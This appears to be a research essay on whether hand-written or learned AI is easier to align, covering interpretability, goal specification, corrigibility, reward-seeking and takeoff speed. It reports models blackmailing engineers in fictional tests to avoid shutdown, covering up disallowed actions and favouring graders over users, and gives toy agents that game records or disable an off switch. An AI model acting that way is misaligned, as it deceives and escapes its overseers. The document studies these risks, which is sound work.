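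If Cammarata is right, networks are less tangled than Bensinger's complaint suggests. But understanding 90% of neurons doesn't mean understanding 90% of behaviour. Suppose a decision depends on ten neurons, and the neurons we don't understand are scattered at random. The chance that we understand all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For a decision that depends on fifty neurons, it is about half a percent. These figures understate how useful our understanding would be, because a partial explanation may often be good enough. But they show why understanding most neurons doesn't guarantee that we understand the network's behaviour. Even someone who knows what each neuron does still has to work out what the neurons do together.

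Other tools are meant to read concepts at a higher level. If someone asks a model which language people speak in the country whose capital is Lima, the model may represent "Peru" in its middle layers without printing it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is designed to detect such intermediate steps. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes a little, and the lens averages many such tables to link activity inside the model to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into clusters, fits a table to each, and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps more reliably than the original, although they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

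None of this comes close to the kind of inspection that MIRI says a safe civilisation should be able to do. In its example, the operators of an AI that develops nanotechnology would want to verify that the AI was thinking only about a particular room, that it represented the intended goal and planned towards it, and that it could not think about humans. Bensinger adds that even a full understanding of a model like GPT-3 might not carry over to the first AGI if the AGI worked in new ways. The complaint about opacity therefore holds up fairly well, though the tools have improved since he made it.

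### Whether written code stays readable

A reply to *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a LessWrong post discussed below, says that old-fashioned symbolic AI would be much easier to analyse than neural networks. This is clearly true of small programs, but what matters is whether it would also be true of a hand-written system as capable as a trained one. Nobody has built such a system, so the best available evidence comes from large rule-based programs with much narrower abilities.

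XCON was one of the most successful expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation used it from about 1980 to work out which components a customer's computer order needed and how they should fit together. Each rule had a condition and an action, and an engineer could read any of them. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON performed well enough, but its engineers found it increasingly hard to change.

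The program only configured computers, but the number of rules and the ways they could affect one another caused trouble. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs, and one rule's action can trigger another that the first rule's author hadn't considered. Even an engineer who managed to learn the whole system would then have to relearn about a dozen rules every working day.

Cyc, Lenat's store of common sense, is thousands of times larger. After four decades it held tens of millions of entries. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to read ten million. The reader would also have to keep track of which context each entry belongs to, because Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts that may contradict each other. An entry about vampires can be true within a novel and false outside it, so reading the entry alone is not enough to predict what the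 system will conclude from it.

A hand-engineered system like Cyc is much better than a language model for an auditor who wants to know why the system made a particular decision. When Cyc derives an answer by logic, it can list the entries it used, and a person can check each step. A language model can also write an explanation, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

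It is far harder to show that no combination of entries will ever lead to a dangerous plan. An auditor would have to rule out chains of reasoning that nobody has seen yet, in a system that can reason better than the auditor. Programmers can sometimes prove that code will always meet a specification, but here they would have to specify what counts as a dangerous plan, which brings back the problem of defining the goal.

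A general hand-engineered AI would probably contain opaque parts too. Programmers failed for decades to write rules that tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, and trained networks now do it easily. Even simple statistical methods become harder to interpret as the task becomes more complex. A basic spam filter keeps a weight for each word, and a person can look up how strongly "lottery" counts against a message. A person would learn almost nothing from a comparable table for recognising speech. At least some of the opacity seems to come from the complexity of the task, in which case writing the system by hand would not remove it.

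MIRI's own reasoning gives some support to this more modest view of hand-engineering. MIRI recommends pessimism about getting reliable behaviour from any complex and novel safety-critical software, and notes that secure software has almost always lagged far behind insecure versions. An opaque network makes the problem worse, but secure software lagged even when people wrote the code.

MIRI's basic argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on neural networks either. MIRI expects that most of the plans that would succeed at a superhumanly ambitious task, such as inventing fast brain emulation, would kill everyone if carried out, because plans for hard tasks work better if they also gather resources and remove possible threats. A hand-engineered planner would search the same plans. Its designers might have a better chance of restricting the search, but they would still need to know which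 restriction to write.

### Pointing at a goal and defining one

The LessWrong user 307th takes the opposite view to Bensinger's, arguing in *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* (2026) that the world was lucky to get large language models. Apart from some points about compute and sudden takeoff, 307th gives two main reasons. One is that the models can speak and have learned about human knowledge and values long before they are capable enough to take over.

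A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of human text, and further training later makes it act as an agent. Between these stages, 307th suggests, developers can ask the model whether the training is giving it bad drives, before those drives become deeply rooted. A seed AI, by contrast, might understand human values only after it had become powerful, and by then it might have no reason to adopt them.

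However, a model can know about values without having them. MIRI compares a model that predicts people to a program that predicts clouds, which doesn't need to be a cloud. Similarly, a con artist can understand a victim's values well without sharing them. A model also may not know what its training is doing to it, or may give the answer that earlier training rewarded. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have sometimes tried to cover up actions that their developers disallowed. Asking a model takes little effort and may well turn up problems, but a reassuring answer is only weak evidence that there are none.

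307th's other main reason is that designers of a hand-written agent would have to define its goal formally, whereas developers of a language model can convey a goal through examples. The developers increase the probability of outputs they like and trust the network to pick up the general pattern. The person Bensinger was replying to had a similar worry. They thought an AI that repeated the kinds of behaviour its training had reinforced seemed safer than one that optimised a written goal, since nobody really knows how to write such a goal.

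Suppose programmers write an agent to manage a hospital and tell it to minimise the number of infections in the hospital's records. This goal is precise, and anyone can read it. Here are some plans the agent could choose, with invented numbers for one month.

| Plan | Patients infected | Infections on record |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Improve cleaning and handwashing | 60 | 60 |
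| Test half as many patients | 100 | 50 |
| Stop testing | 100 | 0 |

A weak agent that can only adjust cleaning schedules will choose better cleaning, and 40 patients will avoid an infection. The programmers may take this as proof that the goal is right. A stronger agent that also controls the laboratory will stop all testing. The goal hasn't changed and the program has no bug in the usual sense, but the agent can now reach a plan that scores higher.

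The programmers could add a rule that the hospital must test every patient, but the agent might then turn away people who look ill or alter the records. Each new rule excludes only the bad plans that somebody thought of, and a more capable agent searches through more plans that nobody anticipated. Adding rules therefore seems hopeless against a superintelligence. Being able to read the goal doesn't help much, because a sensible administrator might have read it and approved it without seeing the problem.

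A language model in the same job would at least have the relevant information, because its training data includes accounts of hospitals that manipulated their figures and of why people disapprove. Whether it would act on that information depends on its training. 307th is fairly hopeful, because neural networks generalise in a well-behaved way and deep learning wouldn't work otherwise. Deep learning's success is good evidence about tasks that resemble the training data. MIRI replies in effect that new scientific work takes an AI far outside its training data in almost every respect, so the evidence is weakest in the cases that matter most.

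Designers of a hand-written agent might avoid having to define all of morality by aiming for corrigibility, which means that the AI lets people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible hospital agent could start with a bad goal, and the staff would stop it once they noticed the empty laboratory. 307th concedes that formally defining corrigibility seems much more promising than formally defining morality, but still thinks it would be fraught.

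An agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even if no one gave it a desire to survive. Suppose it would earn 100 points if it kept running and none if the staff switched it off, and there is a 10% chance that they will. Leaving the switch alone is worth 90 points on average and disabling it is worth 100, so an agent that maximizes its average score would disable it.

The designers might try to fix this by also awarding 100 points when the staff switch the agent off. Now it has no reason to disable the switch. But if a bad month lowers the score it expects from staying on to 95 points, it does better by provoking the staff into switching it off. To prevent that, the award has to match whatever the agent would have earned by continuing, so that it is always indifferent to being switched off. An indifferent agent won't disable the switch, but it won't repair a broken one either, and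 it may build a helper program that has no switch.

Corrigibility is a narrower goal than morality, but nobody has yet defined it in a way that would hold up in a very capable agent. Developers can also train models toward it by rewarding them for accepting correction. Hand-engineering would have an advantage only if the designers found a correct definition and could verify that the rest of the program obeyed it. That would give them much stronger assurance than any set of training examples can.

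### What training instils

The contrast between pointing and defining is not entirely sharp. Learning from human text is a fairly clear case of pointing. But developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a person, program or other model grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores work rather like the hospital's records, because behaviour that fools the grader gets the same reinforcement as behaviour the developers wanted.

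In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models try to help their users or to please their grader. This is normally hard to tell because both aims call for the same behaviour. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it took. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

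That is evidence against an optimistic reading of 307th's argument. The researchers had told the model what users wanted, so it presumably understood their wishes at every stage, yet more training moved it towards satisfying the grader. The result comes from one run, though, and because the model had no safety training, it doesn't show how far released models behave this way. It does show that reinforcement learning can move a model in this direction when nothing counteracts it.

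In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose, for example, that a developer can run a million training attempts. With ten kinds of task, each gets 100,000 attempts, which gives the model plenty of practice at the particular skills each requires. With 100,000 kinds, each gets only ten. Skills that help with a single task then receive little reinforcement, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can help in all million attempts. Genuine helpfulness might also earn reward across many tasks, so varied training won't necessarily produce a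 reward-seeker. But the risk is still awkward for developers, who want variety to make models more general.

A hand-written agent with a fixed goal would not drift in this way, because no training process would change its goal. Its designers could confirm at any time that the goal was the one they had written, but any mistakes in it would remain. If they instead let the agent learn its goal from people's examples or ratings, they would not have to write a perfect definition, but they would again have to find out what the agent had learned.

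## Whether hand-engineered AI would take off faster

A badly chosen goal is less dangerous if people have years to notice the mistake, so it matters how quickly a hand-engineered system would improve once it worked. A seed AI would probably improve quickly, even though it would be slow to build.

### Waiting for an insight

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined an argument popular with technology forecasters. They expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and thought software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades. The paper considered what would happen if the software took much longer.

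Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Why early singularities are softer* that computer hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and twenty times as many people worked in computer science, but machine intelligence hadn't improved nearly as much. Progress seemed to depend on rare ideas and on experiments that people had to run one after another, so ten thousand researchers working for a year probably can't match a thousand working for ten years.

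Suppose one human-level program needs all of the largest computer a project can afford in year 0, and such computers double in power every two years. One project has the right software by year 0, and another doesn't find the missing insight until year 20.

| | Software ready in year 0 | Insight found in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the project can run on the first day | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Copies two years later | 2 | about 2,000 |
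| Wait from the first copy to the thousandth | 20 years | none |

In year 20 both projects have the same computers, unless the early AI has sped up chip-making. But in the first case people have had twenty years to live with a few expensive AIs and learn from their failures, while in the second they get a thousand at once after decades of disappointment with AI. Sandberg expected most societies to be unprepared for this, with little time to make the AIs docile and strong incentives to cut corners on safety. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

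A thousand human-level programs are not yet a superintelligence, though, and might be more like a good research institute. The extra computing power is much more worrying if the program can use it to think faster. The hardware that runs a thousand copies at human speed could instead run ten copies at a hundred times that speed, and each would do a century of thinking in a year.

The argument also depends on the decisive insight coming last. If insights arrive one at a time and each makes programs somewhat better, people will put the spare computers to use along the way. One reason to expect this, from a list of arguments for Hanson's side of the debate with Yudkowsky quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, is that progress in algorithms seems to be driven by progress in hardware. Researchers often discover that a method works by trying it on a machine that has only just become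 powerful enough, in which case software wouldn't lag decades behind hardware.

The amount of spare hardware is uncertain too. Companies now buy enormous numbers of AI chips because deep learning makes money. Without deep learning, they would have much less reason to buy those chips before someone built a seed AI, and its inventor would find fewer large clusters to use. People would still have computers for games, science and business, so I expect the overhang would be smaller but wouldn't disappear.

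### Content and architecture

How abruptly hand-engineered AI would take off depends on how much of intelligence comes from a few large insights. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, and MIRI later published the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces that developers can add or replace separately. He thought content mattered far more. He expected developers to follow common standards, copy one another and gradually build up a shared stock of useful parts. The AI industry as a whole might then grow very quickly, but no single project would get far ahead.

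Hanson's favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated video conferencing and linked text. The team had a huge head start and was improving its own tools, yet it lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

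Hanson also calculated that if a project found twenty deep insights in a row, and each doubled its effectiveness, it would become about a million times as effective. He thought even this was nowhere near enough for a small project to overtake the world, and he saw no evidence that so many powerful insights remained to be found. He had spent nine years in AI research, and Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes him as saying he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

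Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human brain. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of ours, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. Fairly modest changes in brain size and design separate chimpanzees, which use sticks as tools, from humans, who build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky thought a project that found the right architecture could make a similar leap by itself, because its rivals couldn't easily copy the results. For example, two AIs with different designs might each learn what an apple is but store the idea in a form the other couldn't read. Hanson had found it implausible that one AI could go from unnoticed to dominant in a few weeks, but Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary processor can carry out 10^15 sequential steps in a week.

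Cyc, which Hanson admired, fits his picture almost perfectly because other developers could in principle reuse its entries. A seed AI fits Yudkowsky's picture better, since everything depends on a compact design that one team might find and keep secret. Both men saw little to fear from a sudden jump by Cyc. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear it even on a computer the size of the Moon, because more hardware does very little for a program that can't use it well.

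But Cyc's slow growth might not have lasted if the project had succeeded. Lenat hoped people would have to write entries only until the program had enough of them to learn by reading. Suppose the staff add 500,000 entries a year, and the finished program can read a book every minute and take 100 entries from each. It would add more than 50 million a year, about a hundred times as many as the staff. Entries from books might be less useful than handwritten ones, but the labour that had kept progress slow would no longer be needed.

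The success of deep learning counts against some of what both Yudkowsky and Hanson argued. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks in 2008 and wanted AI researchers to understand intelligence before building it. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but language models are much closer to that than to Cyc. Hanson also said that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of human knowledge, which language models do by training on human text. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, which also looks more like what he expected. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than the view he defended had implied.

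Nobody has built a seed AI, so none of this shows how one would behave. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still held that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, a compact seed AI probably can't exist. But Yudkowsky is probably right about how a seed AI would take off, if one can exist.

### What an improvement buys

Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement more exactly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by asking about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI does some work on improving itself, and the improvement lets it do more work. The question is whether the extra work is enough to produce another improvement at least as large. Yudkowsky calls this return k, after the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile.

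If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gains only the natural logarithm of that, about 6.91 units. Adding that gain to its next attempt yields about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, growth continues at a moderate rate, as it has in the world economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, growth is explosive.

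Yudkowsky uses the history of human evolution to argue that k is high. Each new step towards the human brain didn't take evolution ten times as long as the last, so the steps apparently didn't become exponentially harder. He also argues that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming or science in larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could.

The time between rounds matters as much as k. In the first working nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

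An AI can rewrite its code or rent more servers almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years. If each round of improvement makes an AI 10% more capable, its capability doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes about seven hours if a round means editing a program and testing it for an hour, but almost two years if it means training a new network for three months. A seed AI would probably have shorter rounds, especially with plenty of spare hardware, and this may be the best reason to expect it to take off faster at the same k.

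However, nobody knows what k would be. Evolution's record shows how blind selection improved brains, which may be a poor guide to how a program would improve code. Eurisko, the closest thing to a seed AI that anyone has built, never took off. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions with too little support. That is a fair criticism of anyone who is confident of an explosion, but it is less reassuring to someone choosing a route, since a seed AI that stalled would not produce superintelligence.

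### Whether compute slows deep learning

In *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, 307th argues that language models are less likely than hard-coded methods to improve suddenly, whatever the models learn. If progress depended mostly on clever algorithms and hardly at all on compute, 307th says, nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come, and many more groups could try for one. Each would have to put all its people into capability research to avoid losing. Training a large model takes so much compute that only a few companies can compete, and they can spare some people for alignment.

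Tomasik had made a related point about algorithms in general. AIXI has a computable version that is optimal in theory, but it would need an astronomical amount of computation. Any real system has to use approximations and a lot of hardware, so Tomasik expected gradual progress. This argument is convincing when hardware is scarce, but not if a workable algorithm arrives after plenty of hardware has already accumulated.

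Deep learning also has a small overhang, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. A network does roughly three times as much arithmetic to learn from a word as to produce one. If a company trains a model on 15 trillion words in 100 days, the same chips could in principle produce 45 trillion words in the next 100. A person thinking at ten words a second, day and night, would produce about 86 million words in that time, so the chips could match around 500,000 such people. Generating text is less efficient in practice, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but the company would still have a very large workforce on the day training ends.

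The jump is smaller than it sounds because a slightly weaker model was probably already running on nearly as many chips. This is likely because training is expensive, which gives companies good reason to sell each model to pay for the next run. A team working on a seed AI might have nothing useful to sell until the program worked.

The compute limit is also weaker for companies catching up than for those in the lead. Tom Davidson, who models takeoff speeds, has cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms make pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, about ten times as efficient every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $32 million in one year and $3 million in three, even if chips got no cheaper. High costs may therefore not limit a capability to a few companies for long. The leading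 companies could use the same algorithms to train stronger models without buying new chips.

Some improvements need hardly any compute. A reader of 307th's post mentions harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, reminders and a memory. A small team can write a better harness, and it might matter a lot. Steven Byrnes expects a larger change, a new kind of AI that needs little compute. So the compute limit makes a sudden jump less likely under today's methods, but those methods may not last.

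### When AI does the research

Deep learning could still take off quickly without any sudden jump, if AI takes over AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. METR (2026) had earlier estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update to its time horizon plot added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities are still improving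 exponentially.

Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but research also takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR also studied internal data at Anthropic over eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)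 notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It seems fairly clear that progress has sped up, but a doubling is only a rough central guess.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Whether the acceleration continues depends largely on how far researchers can get without more compute. They need chips to test their ideas, and a million brilliant researchers who share one small cluster will spend most of their time waiting. Economists often describe such cases with the formula

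speed = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is research labour and C is compute, both relative to today. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other, and a negative value means that progress needs both. The equal weights here are an assumption. With compute fixed at today's level, the formula gives these speeds:

| Research labour | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
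| 10 times today's | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 2.0 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' argument with a ρ of −0.2, which limits software progress to about 30 times today's pace. That limit would still allow about thirty years of progress in one year. If ρ were −1, AI could at most double the pace.

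Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest bottleneck views, since research has already become about twice as fast without running short of compute. This goes slightly too far, because if AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it sped up research only about 1.7-fold, which is still below a ceiling of 2. But that ceiling would have to be very close, and METR saw no sign of one. Davidson agrees that compute could become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers would need larger training runs to discover them.

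Even with enough compute for experiments, good ideas may become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total past research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the speed of research. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the researchers now work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

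| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 9,000 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 1.3 years |

In an earlier exchange, Davidson gave r a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1. The range includes both the fizzle and the explosion Yudkowsky described, so the answer is still quite uncertain thirteen years after he asked for better estimates. Davidson also expects r to fall as software improves, which would slow an explosion after it began. Since METR's assessment, he has moved moderately towards expecting an explosion, mainly because modest gains in capability produced so much more useful research labour.

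A seed AI might be less constrained by the limit on experiments than a neural network would be. Deep learning researchers run so many experiments because they can't predict which changes will help. A program built on a real theory of intelligence could work out in advance whether many changes would help, and test the rest on small problems. The same understanding that makes hand-engineering attractive for alignment would then remove one of the main things that might slow takeoff.

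## More years in total or more years with the right kind of system

If a seed AI took decades to write and then took off within weeks, researchers would have spent nearly all of those decades without the system they needed to understand. The same worry applies to other slow routes. Perhaps the total number of years matters less than how long researchers can work with systems like the ones that will become superintelligent.

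Kaj Sotala (2022), in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, argued that alignment researchers need to know how AGI works, and that people learn this by building more capable AI. For example, the safety group Redwood Research was studying language models in the hope that the lessons would apply to much stronger AI, and it couldn't have started before deep learning produced such models. Sotala thought capabilities work would go more slowly if people did it early, before computing power and neuroscience had advanced further, which would leave more time to learn from each step. If people put it off, the progress might all happen in a spurt.

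In a discussion under Andrew Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), one reader used "preparation time" to mean the period that matters, from when researchers can first make real technical progress until AGI arrives. Language models may have brought AGI closer, but they also made this period start earlier. The reader guessed, however, that language models come a fairly predictable number of years before AGI, because they are useful enough to drive its development. If so, building them early makes preparation time both start and end earlier, without making it longer.

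### Ten years against six

A comment on Sotala's post uses made-up numbers to compare two worlds. In one, researchers have ten years but don't see the paradigm (the basic kind of system that will become superintelligent) until the last two. In the other, they have six years and can study it throughout.

Let r1 be the safety progress researchers make in a year without the paradigm, and r2 their progress in a year with it. The totals are:

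longer world: 8 × r1 + 2 × r2

shorter world: 6 × r2

The longer world makes more progress if r1 is more than half of r2, because 8 × r1 is then more than 4 × r2. If early work is a tenth as productive as later work, the longer world gets 2.8 units of progress and the shorter one gets 6. If early work is 80% as productive, the longer world gets 8.4.

The break-even point is the number of years lost with the paradigm (four) divided by the number gained before it (eight). The same calculation works for real history, in which deep learning took off in about 2012. In the three versions of events below, progress is counted from 2002 and the dates for superintelligence are invented.

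| Deep learning takes off | Superintelligence arrives | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2028 | 26 × r2 |
| 2012 | 2032 | 10 × r1 + 20 × r2 |
| 2022 | 2036 | 20 × r1 + 14 × r2 |

Starting ten years earlier brings superintelligence only four years closer in this table, because early researchers have worse computers. Each ten-year delay therefore adds ten years without deep learning and removes six years with it, so a later start is better only if r1 is more than 60% of r2.

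But the four years are a guess, and the result depends on them. According to the comment that proposed the example, an earlier start also puts more researcher-hours into deep learning, which brings AGI closer. If starting ten years earlier brought superintelligence ten years closer, researchers would get no extra time with the paradigm and would lose ten years of work before it. The later start would then be better even if that work was nearly worthless.

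Steven Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, compares hurrying towards the final stage to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then go back to work. They would lose years they could have spent on problems they already knew about, and the final stage would still come. Byrnes accepts that Sotala's argument could work if early capability research made AGI arrive more gradually, but he sees no large bottleneck apart from capability research itself. He also finds it hard to guess which advances would shorten the final stage. Sotala expected better neuroscience to shorten it, but the same discoveries might just as well make it start sooner.

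### What early work is worth

There are good reasons to think r1 is low. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2014), describes people as nearsighted about time. Someone who works on a distant danger may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do something that better tools will later make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and at a tenth the shorter world comes out well ahead.

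Sotala's own experience fits this. The strategy research always depended on assumptions about what AGI would look like, and one false assumption could make a whole paper meaningless. A commenter on Critch's post went further and thought most alignment research from before language models would have been a dead end. Much of it assumed that an AGI would behave like a computer program and follow its instructions literally, with disastrous results, whereas something like a language model would probably understand what people meant.

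But access to the right system alone doesn't make r2 high. Another reader of Sotala's post compared AI experiments to testing an engine and learning only that it ran better or worse than expected. To learn much more, engineers have to open the engine and fit sensors inside. Sotala replied that they first need an engine. Both points seem right, and they imply that r2 depends on how many people study the models as well as build them.

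Adding up yearly progress also ignores work that people can't speed up. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, then research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 parallel person-years at once.

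In the ten-against-six example, if one essential idea takes seven years to develop, the shorter world is doomed whatever the value of r2. The longer world is doomed too if researchers can't start on the idea until they see the paradigm. Soares expects the slow part to be theory about how minds work, which people can start without the final system. A reader replied that much of this theory is confused, and that researchers need real systems to tell progress from convincing mistakes.

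It is unclear how long the slow part would be. Byrnes notes that new ideas also need time to spread, and that some scientists never accepted evolution or plate tectonics, so a new generation had to replace them. Ord lists work that has to happen in sequence as a reason to start early, but is less sure of it than of the other reasons, because the business examples seem to involve a couple of years at most. A delay of two or three years might therefore be enough for a new software tool but not for a new theory that most of the field accepts.

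A different reader of Soares's note roughly estimated that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence was worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Going from two years to six is about 1.6 doublings, so the gain would be 0.8 to 1.6%. But the shorter timeline has four fewer years in total, and if each of those years would have lowered the chance of losing the future by more than 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, the loss outweighs the gain. Someone else in the thread expected this preparation time to be negative, because people might build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, for instance by simulating evolution. In that case an early start would add no preparation time.

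### Whether the lessons carry over

Sotala's argument also works only if the lessons from one system apply to the next. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from 2023, argues that they do not. Fears about AGI come largely from generalising from humans, who can plot in secret, deceive each other, and fight over small differences in values. A more intelligent system with the same abilities could do all this better. The essay concludes that if language models show no sign of secret plotting, they are not the kind of system people feared, and aligning them teaches little about how to align that kind.

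The main concern in the essay is that a researcher correctly decides that current models are safe, then later changes the design to remove some limitation without noticing that the argument for safety depended on it. The new system is an AGI that can scheme, but the staff still think of it as a language model with a small improvement, and nobody is looking for scheming.

The same essay predicted that language models, however large, would never make great scientific discoveries on their own, because the limits that made them safe also kept them from being general. That prediction now looks wrong, since AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics. But the essay allowed that models with extra tools or a modified design might no longer count as mere language models, and perhaps today's agents are an example. A fair test of its argument is therefore what happened to safety lessons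 when chatbots became agents.

Several people objected to "nearly no data" at the time. One thought that careful experiments on existing models, including models with deliberately added flaws, could teach people a lot about AGI. The essay's author conceded that the title might not be accurate and that current models offer some evidence about how training shapes a system. Another reader pointed out that someone in 2010 who wanted to understand future language models would have done well to study the small image-recognition networks of that time, since many of the same techniques worked in both. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing carries over, but those lessons were about making networks work, and lessons about controlling them may not last as well.

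Recent evidence suggests that safety lessons carry over partly, and that developers have to check each time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training was on ordinary chats. That had been enough when people mostly used Claude for chatting, but not once it could use tools and act by itself. The old training left a serious gap even though the basic paradigm had stayed the same.

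Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations that tempt a model to act unethically, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model resisted lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. A much smaller set of chats worked just as well, even though in these the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. This set also improved behaviour more on a broader test.

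A lesson from chat did carry over to agents, but only when the training explained why an action was right. This is encouraging for the preparation-time argument, since researchers could hardly have discovered it without models to experiment on. But the result covers only two uses of one model. After Anthropic had mostly fixed the blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found new kinds of failure in later models from several companies.

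Other studies also find that safety doesn't always improve from one model to the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models by developing attacks on each and replaying them on the others. Resistance did not rise steadily, though the study was small (three runs per model). *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families and found that later training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may systematically weaken safety, so a new model could have an older one's abilities but be less safe.

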